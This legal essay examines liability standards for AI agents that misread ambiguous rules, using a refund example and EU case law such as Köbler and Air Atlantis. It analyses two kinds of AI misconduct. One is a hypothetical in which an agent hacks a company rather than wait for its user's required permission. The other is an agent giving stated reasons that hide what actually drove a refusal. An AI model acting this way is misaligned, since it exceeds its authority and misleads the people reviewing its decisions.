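These grades are far more forgiving than the Hand formula. At 40% confidence, the refund agent would face an expected loss of $240 to save $40. Under the formula it needs 90% confidence, which the Federal Bar Association panel grades as "will", meaning a virtually certain position. But the tax grades are stricter than the manifest-error standard, which shows that a legal system can set workable standards between that one and the Hand formula.

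Some of the leniency makes sense because the taxpayer pays the missing tax either way, so the penalty only has to discourage weak positions. Similarly, a retailer that refunds every customer hurt by an agent's wrong interpretation could decide whether there should be further consequences based on how sound the interpretation was.

Paid tax preparers are the closest comparison to AI agents because they interpret rules on someone else's behalf. Congress applied the same two standards to them in 2008. According to the law firm Foster Garvey's *New Bailout Law Bails Out More Than Just Financial Institutions*, a preparer needs substantial authority for an undisclosed position and a reasonable basis for a disclosed one.

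### Acting while flagging the doubt

The disclosure rule suggests a third option besides acting and asking, which is to act and disclose the ambiguity. The agent can refuse the refund and tell the customer: "We counted your 30 days from the first parcel. Our policy does not say which parcel counts, and you can ask the returns manager to decide."

Suppose this note and the reviews it prompts cost $10 on average and lead to the correction of three-quarters of wrong refusals. (Both figures are made up.) At 85% confidence, refusing without comment has an expected cost of $60, and a referral costs $40. Refusing with a note has an expected cost of $25, which is $10 for the note and reviews plus $15 for the quarter of wrong refusals that go uncorrected. On these figures, the note is the cheapest option when the agent's confidence is between 70% and about 97%.

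A careful agent would therefore refer fewer questions than the simple formula suggests, and would more often act and add a note admitting its doubt. But these notes suit questions that come up only occasionally. When one reading governs 50 customers, a single referral costs $40, while 50 notes at $10 each cost $500. Notes also suit reversible decisions, such as a refund that the retailer refuses in April and can still pay in May.

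Tax law gives some guidance on what should count as a flag. The taxpayer discloses a position to the authority that can challenge it, and must do so again every year if the item recurs. For some penalties, the disclosure form must identify the particular provision or ruling at issue. Neither an internal log entry that nobody reads nor a general notice that AI can make mistakes would meet these conditions.

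Disclosure also shouldn't excuse a bad reading. Before 1993, a disclosed position only had to be "not frivolous", and disclosure was a defence to the negligence penalty. Congress then raised the minimum to a reasonable basis and removed that defence, as summarized in the Code of Federal Regulations. A similar minimum would stop a retailer from attaching a note to every refusal and leaving customers to find the mistakes. Some customers won't ask for a review even when they should, so the retailer should measure how many wrong refusals are caught because of its notes.

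### Hindsight

By the time a court considers the refund, somebody with authority has ruled that the second parcel counts. Knowing this can make the agent's doubt on 8 April seem greater than it was. If the agent's 95% confidence in its reading was accurate, the expected loss was $20 and the agent was right not to ask. A judge who knows that the reading was wrong may put its chances of being correct at 80%, calculate an expected loss of $80 and find negligence. If judges did this regularly, they would treat every wrong reading as careless, and a negligence standard would produce the same results as strict liability but with higher legal fees.

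Htin argues that hindsight is especially harmful in AI cases. Engineers can find a sheared bolt and work out what a professional should have foreseen, but often nobody can explain why a neural network failed, so courts judge by the outcome. Htin cites no experiments with judges on this point, and the argument applies less to a failure to refer a question than to most other AI failures. A court can decide whether the question was open from the policy, the guidance and evidence of how others read the rule, without knowing what happened inside the model.

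Hindsight can distort a judge's view of which question is being decided, as well as the judge's view of the odds. Once the manager has ruled, the answer may seem to have been obvious all along. That makes the agent's reading seem foolish, but it should also make a referral seem unnecessary, since nobody needs to ask about an obvious rule. The judge can then blame the agent for not knowing the answer, when the allegation was that it failed to ask.

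Tax law limits hindsight by fixing the date on which a taxpayer's position is judged. Under the eCFR rule, the taxpayer needs substantial authority either when filing the return or on the last day of the tax year, so a later ruling doesn't count. Two conflicting readings can both have substantial authority, so an official can't infer that a reading was unreasonable merely because it lost. Courts could adopt both the fixed date and this limit on inference for AI agents.

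A reviewer inside the retailer can go further and judge the file without knowing the outcome. Someone removes the manager's decision, mixes the case with others in which the agent turned out to be right, and asks a few staff whether they would have referred it. A second opinion helps less if the person giving it knows the result. For example, IRS supervisors must approve most of these penalties in writing, but they know that the examiner has rejected the taxpayer's reading.

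### Proof and custom

Courts could reduce the cost of proving negligence, and that cost is a main argument for strict liability. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference from missing or selective logs, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Tax law similarly defines negligence to include failing to keep adequate books and records. In the refund example, the retailer would have to produce a record of how the agent decided or risk losing the case.

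Htin goes further, proposing to presume negligence whenever an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. Developers could rebut the presumption by showing that they followed a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. The presumption would lower the customer's costs, but it would be too easy to rebut in the refund case. A company can document every step of a general framework without anyone asking what happens when an order comes in two parcels. Evidence about the refund rule, such as a test on split deliveries or a working way to reach the manager, would show more about whether anybody took care.

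A more basic objection is that organizations have not used AI agents long enough to establish a custom about when one should ask, and courts often judge a surgeon or a ship's crew by what others in the trade do. But courts have never needed a custom to find negligence. Hand thought custom might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, but he also cited an 1843 case in which the court held a schooner liable for having nobody on board, although leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. A court that knows roughly how burdensome a referral is and how much harm a mistake does can apply the formula without waiting for a custom to form.

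Courts will usually not know the probability of a mistake. Htin suggests collecting it through databases of AI failures, which would help with common faults but probably not with one retailer's returns policy. The retailer can produce its own figure by having the agent record, before each referral, the reading it would have adopted, and then counting how often the manager disagreed. Since this count covers only the questions the agent referred, the manager would also need to check a random sample of those the agent settled alone.

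## The case for liability only for manifest error

Estimating how often an agent misreads a returns policy is a lot of work for a $400 claim. Under the manifest-error standard, a court can skip most of it. The court looks for something in the record that made the refusal on 8 April inexcusable, such as a ruling by the returns manager that the agent had read and ignored. If it finds nothing, it treats the agent's reading of the policy as wrong but reasonable, and the customer bears the loss.

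### Room to disagree

Before the manager decides which parcel counts, two careful readers can choose different dates without either missing anything. Making whoever turns out to be wrong pay won't improve anyone's reading, but it will encourage people to hand the question to someone else or give in to whichever side is more likely to sue.

The incentives are also lopsided. Someone who answers a hard question correctly usually gets nothing for it, while someone who answers it wrongly is penalized, so the safest course is to escalate every debatable question. Managers then have to answer many questions for which either answer would have been acceptable. A negligence standard should prevent this by excusing reasonable readings, but a court that applies it with hindsight will sometimes blame a careful reader. If liability requires manifest error, a court can misjudge a reading somewhat without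 holding the reader liable.

The best-developed version of this argument concerns judges. In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021*, Bobek (2021), then an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), quotes his colleague Wahl. Wahl thought that a national top court should be free to decide without asking the CJEU if it was sure enough of its reading to take the responsibility, "and possibly the blame".

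*Contemporary Issues Regarding Member State Liability for Infringements of EU Law* (Demark, 2020) describes how governments argued against liability when the CJEU first had to decide whether a state should pay for its top court's mistakes. Britain stressed the independence of judges, and France stressed the finality of judgments. Austria argued that a supreme court cannot end disputes if someone later re-examines its reading of the law. The CJEU replied that a damages claim has a different purpose and different parties from the original case, and that the state pays, not the judge. But it limited liability to exceptional cases because of the nature of judging and the need for legal certainty.

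Much of this does not apply to a refund agent. A supreme court sits at the top of a hierarchy and has to end disputes, but nobody needs the agent's refusal to be final, and the returns manager can overrule it in an afternoon. The point about open questions and the worry about a flood of referrals still apply. The case for the standard is therefore strongest where the agent makes many small decisions, asking is expensive, and a customer can get a refusal reviewed without suing.

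### Why Köbler lost

The CJEU set out the test in *Gerhard Köbler v Republik Österreich* (2003). Austria paid a special increment to professors with 15 years' service at Austrian universities. Köbler, a German professor, asked Austria to count his years at German universities as well. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court refused, and he sued the state for damages in a civil court in Vienna, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

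The CJEU held that a state must pay for a decision of its top court if three conditions are met:

- The rule that the court broke is meant to give rights to individuals.
- The breach is sufficiently serious.
- The breach directly caused the loss.

A top court's breach is sufficiently serious only if it is manifest. The court hearing the damages claim decides this by weighing all the circumstances, including how clear and precise the rule was, whether the breach was deliberate, whether the error was excusable, any position an EU institution had taken, and whether the top court had failed in its duty to refer. A decision in manifest breach of the CJEU's own case-law is always sufficiently serious. But Demark notes that in *Hochtief Solutions* (2019) the CJEU treated a court's apparent disregard of a ruling in the same proceedings as one factor for the national court to weigh.

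The CJEU agreed with Köbler that the increment broke EU law, because it discouraged professors from moving between countries and a wish to reward loyalty could not justify it. He still received no damages, because EU law did not expressly cover the point, the CJEU had never answered it, and the answer was not obvious. The Austrian court's error was also unintentional, since it had misread an earlier CJEU judgment.

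This outcome is awkward for anyone who wants the standard to encourage referrals, because it made a court's error easier to excuse on the questions that most needed referring. Under the CILFIT test, a top court must refer a question when the answer is not obvious. In *Köbler*, the same lack of an obvious answer helped to excuse the error.

Suppose the refund agent's only guidance was a note from the manager saying that, for furniture delivered in pieces, the 30-day return period starts when the last piece arrives. The agent reads the note, wrongly decides that it applies only to furniture, and refuses to take back the coffee machine. Under the reasoning in *Köbler*, the customer has no claim. Under a negligence standard, the retailer would probably have to pay, because the note should have raised enough doubt to justify spending $40 on a question.

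Köbler lost his claim, and few claimants since have won. Varga and Havu, in *In Search of a 'Manifest Infringement of the Applicable Law'*, count only about 35 reported cases in the 28 member states between 2003 and 2016. Courts awarded compensation in four, one each in Italy, Finland, Sweden and Bulgaria. The count is old and leaves out unreported cases. It is also unclear from the count how much of the shortage comes from the manifest-error standard, since Varga and Havu also attribute it to other remedies and to national courts' reluctance to accept that judges can cause liability. But Demark reports a fear that the remedy would become an "empty shell", because the CJEU never defined how bad an error must be to count as manifest.

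### The Air Atlantis case

The Portuguese charter airline Air Atlantis closed in 1993 and its staff lost their jobs. Its main shareholder, the airline TAP, took over some of its charter flights that May. TAP used four planes that Air Atlantis had flown, along with office equipment, and took back some staff it had previously lent to the company, according to Thompsons' *Carrying on activities*. EU law protects employees when a business changes hands, so other former employees claimed jobs at TAP.

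The Lisbon Labour Court agreed with the employees, but the Court of Appeal held that they had sued too late. The Supreme Court ruled against them on 25 February 2009, the date given in EU Law Live's *AG Ćapeta delivers Opinion on State liability*. It refused to ask the CJEU what "transfer of a business" meant. The employees then sued Portugal, and a Lisbon court referred that case to the CJEU.

In 2015, in *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, the CJEU held that TAP's takeover of the flights was a transfer and that the Supreme Court should have referred the question. As Bobek explains, the CJEU accepted that a top court may find an answer obvious even when lower courts have disagreed about it. In this case, however, courts within Portugal had disagreed, and courts in several countries had also found "transfer of a business" so difficult that they had asked the CJEU about it.

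Bobek finds this hard to reconcile with *X and van Dijk*, where a lower Dutch court had already referred the same question to the CJEU. The CJEU still allowed the Dutch Supreme Court to treat the answer as obvious and rule without waiting for the reply. He thinks the CJEU applied two different tests. In the Dutch case it deferred to the judges' own view, while in the Portuguese case it held that the judges should have realised from the circumstances that the answer was not obvious.

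The employees won in Luxembourg, but the Portuguese courts still dismissed their damages claim, partly because they thought the 2015 judgment relied on case-law from after 2009. The Supreme Court eventually referred its own 2009 decision to the CJEU, asking whether it had been a sufficiently serious breach.

### Two judgments on the same day

On 8 September 2026, the CJEU answered this question and a related one from a Romanian court. The CJEU's press release *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) summarizes both judgments.

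In the Romanian case, C-163/24, a farmer applied in 2007 for agricultural aid on 264.71 hectares. The authorities found only 180.62 hectares eligible and rejected his application. In 2012 the Bucharest Court of Appeal refused to ask the CJEU what the regulation meant, and the farmer later sued Romania. The CJEU held that a state is not liable for a failure to refer unless the national court also broke another EU rule meant to give individuals rights. The rule on identifying farmland exists only to protect the EU's finances, so it gave the farmer no right to enforce. He also could not rely on another regulation's provision on excusable errors, because of the way he had acted.

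Bobek wrote in 2021 that the duty to refer is not a rule intended to confer rights on individuals. The same distinction applies to the retailer's rules. "Ask the manager when a rule is unclear" is for the retailer's own benefit, and a customer should not be able to sue merely because the agent ignored it. The promise of a refund within 30 days is different because the retailer makes it to customers. An internal rule that refunds above $300 need a second signature protects the retailer's money, so misreading that rule alone would not give the customer a claim. The retailer might still discipline whoever configured the agent.

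The Portuguese case, C-293/24, passed this first hurdle because the rules on business transfers protect employees. The CJEU then named three facts as decisive for how serious the breach was:

- Case-law from before 2009 already pointed to the answer that the CJEU gave in 2015, and the Supreme Court had made several errors in interpreting the law.
- The Supreme Court departed from that case-law without referring, although it had a duty to refer.
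- It could not have been unaware that the CJEU was already considering whether the approach it took complied with EU law. This made the breach inexcusable.

The CJEU concluded that the breach appeared serious enough, but left the Portuguese court to verify this and to decide whether the breach had caused the employees' loss. The employees therefore still had no final answer 33 years after losing their jobs.

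The two rulings on Air Atlantis can be reconciled, even though the 2015 ruling found the law uncertain enough that the Supreme Court had to ask about it and the 2026 ruling found that the answer had been apparent all along. Courts across Europe may struggle with a broad concept such as "transfer of a business" even though earlier judgments point to the answer for a particular takeover. The Supreme Court could lawfully have followed those judgments or asked whether they still held, but it did neither. An agent with a relevant ruling in its files has the same two options, and it makes a manifest error when it departs from the ruling on its own authority.

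### What to look for in an agent's record

Each of these facts has a counterpart that a reviewer can check in the refund agent's files. The last two rows of the table come from the factors in *Köbler*.

| What counts against a court | What to look for in the agent's record |
|---|---|
| Earlier case-law already gave the answer | A ruling by the manager on split deliveries, dated before 8 April, in files the agent could search |
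| It departed from the case-law without referring | A refusal that conflicts with the ruling, and no question to the manager in the log |
| It must have known of a pending reference on the same point | An open ticket that puts the same question to the manager |
| It broke the rule deliberately | An instruction to refer split deliveries, which the agent had received before it refused |
| An EU institution had taken a position | A help page or a note from the legal department that counts from the last parcel |

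Dates are easy to check if the system records them automatically. The Portuguese courts argued for years about whether the relevant case-law came before or after the decision. In the refund case, a reviewer only needs to know when the manager's ruling entered the files and which version the agent could see on 8 April.

The agent's knowledge is harder to determine. If the ruling was in the manager's private inbox, the agent made no manifest error by missing it. But the retailer had the answer and kept it where the agent could not find it. The CJEU treated Portugal's Supreme Court as one institution that could not have been unaware of the pending case. A court could likewise treat the retailer as knowing whatever any part of its returns operation knew. This matters because a retailer may run hundreds of copies of the same agent. If one copy opens a ticket about split deliveries on Monday and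 another refuses a refund on Tuesday, the retailer should not be able to plead that the second copy never saw the ticket. Otherwise it could reduce its liability by isolating each conversation.

An open ticket does not prove that the question is difficult, since a confused new employee may have filed it. In *X and van Dijk*, a pending question did not prevent a top court from finding the answer obvious, and in the Air Atlantis case there was also a departure from case-law. For an agent, though, the ticket should count for more than the pending question did in *X and van Dijk*. The retailer is already paying the manager to answer, so the agent can attach the customer's request to the ticket and wait. This adds only a delay, and refusing a $400 refund to avoid a short wait would be hard to excuse.

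Somebody also has to decide whether an old ruling covers the new case. A ruling on "orders that arrive in several parcels" plainly covers the coffee machine, but a ruling on furniture delivered in pieces might not. The manifest-error standard is easy to apply when the ruling plainly covers the case. When coverage is unclear, the parties would argue about how close the ruling came, much as they would argue about reasonable care under a negligence standard.

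### An empty file is a good defence

The obvious objection is that this standard lets agents interpret rules with great confidence and little basis. A confident agent will seldom escalate a question. Unless something in the record contradicts its reading, that reading stays within the range of reasonable disagreement and the retailer owes nothing.

Applying a manifest-error standard to a retailer raises an added problem. The Portuguese Supreme Court had no control over what the CJEU had decided before 2009, but a retailer employs the manager who issues the rulings and designs the system that stores them. If the retailer leaves its rules vague, issues no guidance and closes tickets without a written answer, its file will be empty and every wrong reading will look debatable. A pure manifest-error standard therefore discourages the retailer from adding the half sentence that settles split deliveries,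 which strict liability would encourage.

One fix is to apply the standard to the retailer's conduct over time as well as to the single refusal. If several customers have complained about the two-parcel question, the complaint records show that the retailer knew about the question and failed to answer it, even if its policy files contain nothing on it.

### Bobek against "no reasonable doubt"

Another repair would be a much stricter duty to ask, requiring an agent to refer a question whenever it has any reasonable doubt. EU law has had such a duty since CILFIT, and Bobek argues that it does not work. No judge can complete the test as a checklist, because that would require comparing every language version of a provision and knowing how courts in all the other member states would read it. Treating its criteria as optional tools would let each judge choose the convenient ones, and then nobody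 could enforce the test fairly. Bobek also cites Wahl's remark that judges would almost never find a truly clear case under the test.

Bobek's evidence is that hardly any court applies the CILFIT test as written. French supreme courts ask whether a question presents a "serious difficulty". Where national constitutional courts enforce the duty to refer, they mostly look for interpretations that are arbitrary or obviously untenable, which is close to a manifest-error standard. According to Bobek, even the CJEU doesn't apply its own criteria. He predicts that if top courts did start to follow CILFIT to the letter, the CJEU's caseload would grow by several orders of magnitude and the system would soon collapse. He therefore sees the courts' disobedience as a sign that they understand the system. Fahringer, who also found courts settling contentious points without referring them, sees this practice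 as a threat to uniform law. Both could be right, since a court can ignore an impossible test and still refer too few questions.

Bobek does not propose to leave courts to their own judgment. He would require a top court to refer when a case meets three conditions:

- It raises a general question of interpretation, one likely to come up again.
- There is objectively more than one reasonable answer.
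- Existing CJEU case-law does not supply the answer.

The important change is that the duty to refer depends on whether there are plausible alternative readings, rather than on how sure the judge feels. If nobody can name a second plausible reading, even an unsure judge need not refer. But a judge must refer when two final judgments conflict, however certain he or she is of the answer. Bobek does not expect judges to search for such conflicts, but they cannot ignore those the parties raise.

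This test suits an AI agent better than CILFIT does, because a reviewer can apply it without knowing how confident the agent was. The two-parcel question will recur, there is an argument for each date, and the manager has not ruled, so the agent must ask. A one-off $5 dispute does not meet the first condition, and neither does a new set of facts under a settled rule. Bobek gives the example of airlines, which must compensate passengers for a disruption unless "extraordinary circumstances" caused it. He argues that once the CJEU has defined the phrase, national courts can decide for themselves whether it covers a deer or a naked man on the runway. Likewise, once the manager has ruled that the last parcel counts, the agent need not ask again about an order in three parcels.

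### The duty to give reasons

Bobek wrote his opinion for *Consorzio Italian Management*, a dispute in which contractors wanted a higher price for cleaning railway stations in Sardinia. Italy's Council of State had already asked the CJEU about the matter once. After the CJEU replied, the contractors proposed more questions, and the Council wanted to know whether it had to refer those too.

The CJEU did not adopt Bobek's test. Its judgment of 6 October 2021 kept the three CILFIT exceptions and eased one of the demands he had called impossible, so national courts do not have to examine every language version, as Lexis PSL's *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort* (2021) notes. But when the CJEU announced the ruling, it emphasized that a top court that decides not to refer must show in its reasons which exception applies.

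This is the main reply to the objection about confident self-interpretation. A court remains free to decide, but it has to show others the basis for its decision. An agent under the same duty could not refuse the refund on 8 April without giving a reason. It would have to write that the choice of parcel made no difference, that the manager had already ruled on it, or that the answer was obvious. The first two would be false, and a reviewer could see that within minutes.

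The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, has given the duty some force. *Gondert v Germany* concerned a former partner in the German office of an international law firm, whose pension scheme treated him less favourably than younger partners. A Frankfurt appeal court held that EU law allowed the difference. He asked Germany's Federal Court to let him appeal and to refer the question to the CJEU. The Federal Court refused. It said it had considered whether it had to refer the question, but did not explain why it didn't. On 16 December 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found that this unexplained refusal violated his right to a fair trial (SUD.UA, *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court*, 2026). The Federal Court had not indicated whether it thought the question irrelevant, already answered or obvious. By that standard, an agent that writes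 only "I considered whether to escalate and decided not to" has not given a reason.

*Remling*, the Dutch immigration case of March 2026, extends the duty further. The authorities refused to let a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children live in the Netherlands because he held a residence permit in Spain. The Dutch Council of State thought that the case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered his argument, and it planned to dismiss his appeal with a standard formula. It assured the CJEU that it always examines an appeal in full, even when its short reasons do not show this. The CJEU held that the formula was not enough, although a court may adopt a lower court's reasons if they are proper.

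The two European courts differ on when the duty begins. In Strasbourg, a party has to ask for a referral and explain why. Under *Remling*, a party only has to rely on EU law, and the duty can arise even without that if the national court has to raise the point itself. The broader trigger is the better model for refunds. A customer who writes "but the grinder only came on 12 March" has raised the two-parcel question without knowing that referrals exist, and the agent should have to address it.

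Neither *Remling* nor *Gondert* makes missing reasons a ground for damages, and the Romanian judgment ties compensation to the breach of a rule that protects the claimant. In *Consorzio*, however, the Italian government suggested that good reasons reduce a state's liability for not referring. For AI agents, a court could combine the two ideas by presuming a manifest error whenever an agent misreads an open rule and the retailer cannot produce a reason recorded at the time. The Dutch court complained that writing reasons takes too long, but that objection hardly applies to software that can write a paragraph in seconds.

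### Can an agent's reasons bear the same weight?

A weakness of written reasons is that a language model can easily produce a fluent case for either decision. The reasons may also leave out whatever drove the agent's choice. For example, an agent might refuse a refund because its instructions stress keeping refunds low, then explain the refusal with a paragraph on the ordinary meaning of "delivery".

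Judges can also give reasons that were not their real ones, and nobody can check. As Bobek describes its approach, the Strasbourg court checks only that the national court explained why it did not refer a question, without examining whether the explanation was correct. Such reasons still have some value because judges sign them. Lawyers will quote a bad reason back to the same court in the next case, and a judge who reverses their reasoning has to account for the change. An AI agent that handles refunds has no reputation to lose, and it may decide the same request differently on another run.

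An agent's reasons are therefore more useful as claims to check than as evidence of how the model reached its decision. If the agent writes that a ruling of 3 February settles the matter, a reviewer can check the ruling. If the ruling does settle it, the agent was entitled to proceed, whatever drove its decision. The same holds if the agent writes that the request would be in time on either reading, since a reviewer can count the days.

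A claim that the answer is obvious is much harder to check this way, because it is about how other people would read the rule. *Remling* generally requires courts to give a fuller explanation here, but a fuller explanation from an agent proves little, because an agent can write extra paragraphs with no effort. Blind readings by a few employees, or by models from different developers, are better evidence. If those readings split between the two dates, the answer was not obvious, however well the agent argued for it.

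A retailer can also test whether the agent's stated reason affected its decision, which nobody can do with a judge. It can remove the ruling the agent cited and run the same request 50 times. If the agent refuses just as often without the ruling, something else probably caused the refusal. Or the retailer can change a detail that should not matter, such as the price. If the agent counts from the first parcel when the machine costs $400 and from the last when it costs $20, it is basing its answer on the price rather than on the meaning of "delivery".

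These tests show how an agent tends to behave, not what happened in one conversation on 8 April, and they can be run only if the developer keeps the old version of the model available. They would also bring back much of the expense that the manifest-error standard is meant to avoid. A retailer might reasonably run them on a sample of decisions each quarter, but a court hearing a single $400 claim would have to rely on the parts of the agent's reasons that it can check against the files.

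## Whether the deployer, the developer or the policy owner should answer

If a clerk had carelessly refused the refund on 8 April, the retailer would be vicariously liable, even if it had hired, trained and supervised the clerk carefully. A court would judge the clerk by a negligence standard but hold the retailer strictly liable.

Other pairings are possible. Under *Köbler*, a state is liable for its highest court's errors even if the government was not at fault, but only if the errors are manifest. A legislature could likewise make retailers liable for every careless failure by an AI agent to refer a question, or only for inexcusable failures.

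English law does not currently treat an AI agent like the clerk. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed panel of judges, barristers and academics, published a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarizes the reasoning: an employer is vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The retailer could be vicariously liable for an employee who configured the agent carelessly, but not for the agent.

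If the retailer did everything a careful deployer would do, but the agent still misread the rule in a way that would have been careless in a clerk, the customer would have no negligence claim because no person was negligent. Had a clerk made the same mistake, the customer would win against the clerk's employer. A retailer could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and its customers would have no say in the change.

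Two other rules narrow the gap. The first is that some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that whoever owes them stays responsible when someone or something else does the work. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, so it would probably have to answer for an agent that misread its admission rules and turned a patient away, even if the hospital had chosen the agent carefully.

The other rule, which is simpler and matters more for refunds, is that the customer doesn't need to prove negligence if the 30-day promise is part of the contract of sale. A retailer that owes a refund and doesn't pay it has broken the contract, however carefully its agent read the terms. Fault still matters when the customer claims for something the contract doesn't cover, or when the retailer tries to recover the $400 from somebody else.

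Some scholars would close the gap by treating the agent as an employee. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms*, cited in Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. A court applying such a model would still need one of the standards for a reasonable agent to decide what counts as carelessness in software.

Older cases held companies liable for what their computers did by treating the computer as a tool. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, collects several, including a 1972 American decision that held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had issued. On this view, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. Taken literally, this is strict liability, since a tool can't be judged careful or careless.

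Regulators can assign responsibility for an AI agent without settling whether it has legal personality. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

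### The deployer chose the agent

The retailer controls the agent's work and its referral settings, and keeps the savings from automation. The customer may not know that a developer exists.

The leading example of a deployer having to answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but a page on the airline's website said he could not. When he applied, Air Canada refused. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page.

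Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him inaccurate information, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

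The tribunal applied a negligence standard, but Sookman complains that it hardly explained why the airline had been negligent. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the system, and argued that a careful company's chatbot can still give a wrong answer. Without that evidence, the tribunal had little to consider except the wrong answer, so the result looks much like strict liability.

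*Moffatt* strongly supports making the deployer answer to the customer, but it offers little guidance on when an agent should refer a question. The airline's fare policy was clear and the chatbot misstated it, so a policy owner would have had nothing to decide. The decision also may not concern AI in the usual sense. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the airline had not used AI to develop the chatbot.

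A deployer can also correct many errors faster than anyone else. The CMA gives the example of a refund agent that sometimes overlooks a company's extended returns policy. It expects the business to have someone suitably experienced review the agent's exchanges with customers, and to fix its prompts or workflows quickly. A retailer that finds a split-delivery problem could tell the agent within the hour to refer every such order.

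### The developer built the model's confidence

A retailer can only compensate for problems it has found. Suppose it tells its agent to refer any question on which its confidence is below 90%. If the agent always overstates its confidence by five points, the retailer can raise the threshold to 95%. But if the agent reports 95% both on questions it gets right 99% of the time and on questions it gets right 70% of the time, no threshold will separate the two groups. The retailer could check samples by hand until it found a pattern, but only the developer can train the model to distinguish the two groups.

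Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the developer of an AI system is generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. He reasons that developers choose the training data, the model's design and its safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety across everyone who buys the product. He adds that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard for others to find or repair a defect.

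But Herbosch would hold users responsible when they know the risks. If a doctor uses a tool while fully aware of its error rate, he sees little sense in blaming only the developer. Making developers pay for every misuse could also keep imperfect but useful tools off the market. In the refund case, this reasoning would give a developer some protection if it disclosed that its agent misses one required referral in 50. A disclaimer that "the agent may make mistakes" should give much less, because a retailer can't learn from it where to add a check.

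A developer also knows little about any one retailer's rules. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that a working group of Singaporean lawyers, academics and company representatives disagreed about how to divide responsibility. Some members would expect model developers to deal with general risks and deployers with the risks of a particular use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should build in stronger safeguards from the start.

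The group tested these views on a hypothetical case in which an AI agent fails to ask for permission. Alice tells her agent to get her permission before any high-impact action, then instructs it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The document with her card details is temporarily offline, so the agent hacks the company that stores it. The agent writes in its reasoning that it should consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up.

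The group listed what each party controlled. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and could disclose how often it asks for confirmation. The company that built the assistant could test for unsafe shortcuts and provide controls for human approval. Alice could give clear instructions, and she had done so. The group then considered whether the harm might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. If so, a negligence standard would leave the loss with the victims.

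A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that, under current English law, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The developer of a specialized application is more likely to owe one. The UKJT gives the example of a tool for reading medical scans, whose developer may owe a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A company that sells a refund agent looks more like this developer, though a wrong refund decision causes financial loss rather than physical harm.

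The UKJT also suggests that a developer is more likely to take on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. This seems to discourage developers from fixing an overconfident agent. A&O Shearman expects developers to have a stronger reason to fix it, because leaving a known fault in place may expose them to more claims and weaken their defence.

### Product liability stops short of a lost refund

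Product liability might give the customer a direct claim against the developer, because the European Union has recently extended it to software. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers damage that defective products cause to natural persons, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

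The directive does not cover the customer's $400. It compensates for death and personal injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Under one of its recitals, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without any of these harms, does not trigger liability by itself. A patient who became seriously ill after an agent misread a hospital's rules might therefore have a claim, but a shopper who didn't get a refund would not.

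The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive but dropped it. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier by presuming a causal link in some circumstances once a victim had shown fault. Without it, victims must rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

Other legal systems make it no easier to hold the developer liable. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that the British statute on defective products covers only tangible goods and probably won't cover software supplied as a service. Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses from AI. Herbosch points out that claimants in the United States can use strict liability for manufacturing defects, but that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, which they judge by a test closer to negligence. He proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Even then, the claimant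 probably couldn't recover the $400, because American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses.

California's AB 316 rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence, so the argument the tribunal rejected in *Moffatt* would fail there too. But the statute doesn't rank developers and deployers or divide the loss between them, and each can still argue that someone else was more at fault.

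### The policy owner wrote the gap

The returns manager could have prevented the dispute by adding "of the last parcel" to the rule. Contract law already takes account of who drafted an ambiguous term. Under *contra proferentem*, a court that cannot otherwise resolve the ambiguity reads the term against the party that wrote it. Under the EU version for consumer contracts, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails if the meaning of a written term is in doubt.

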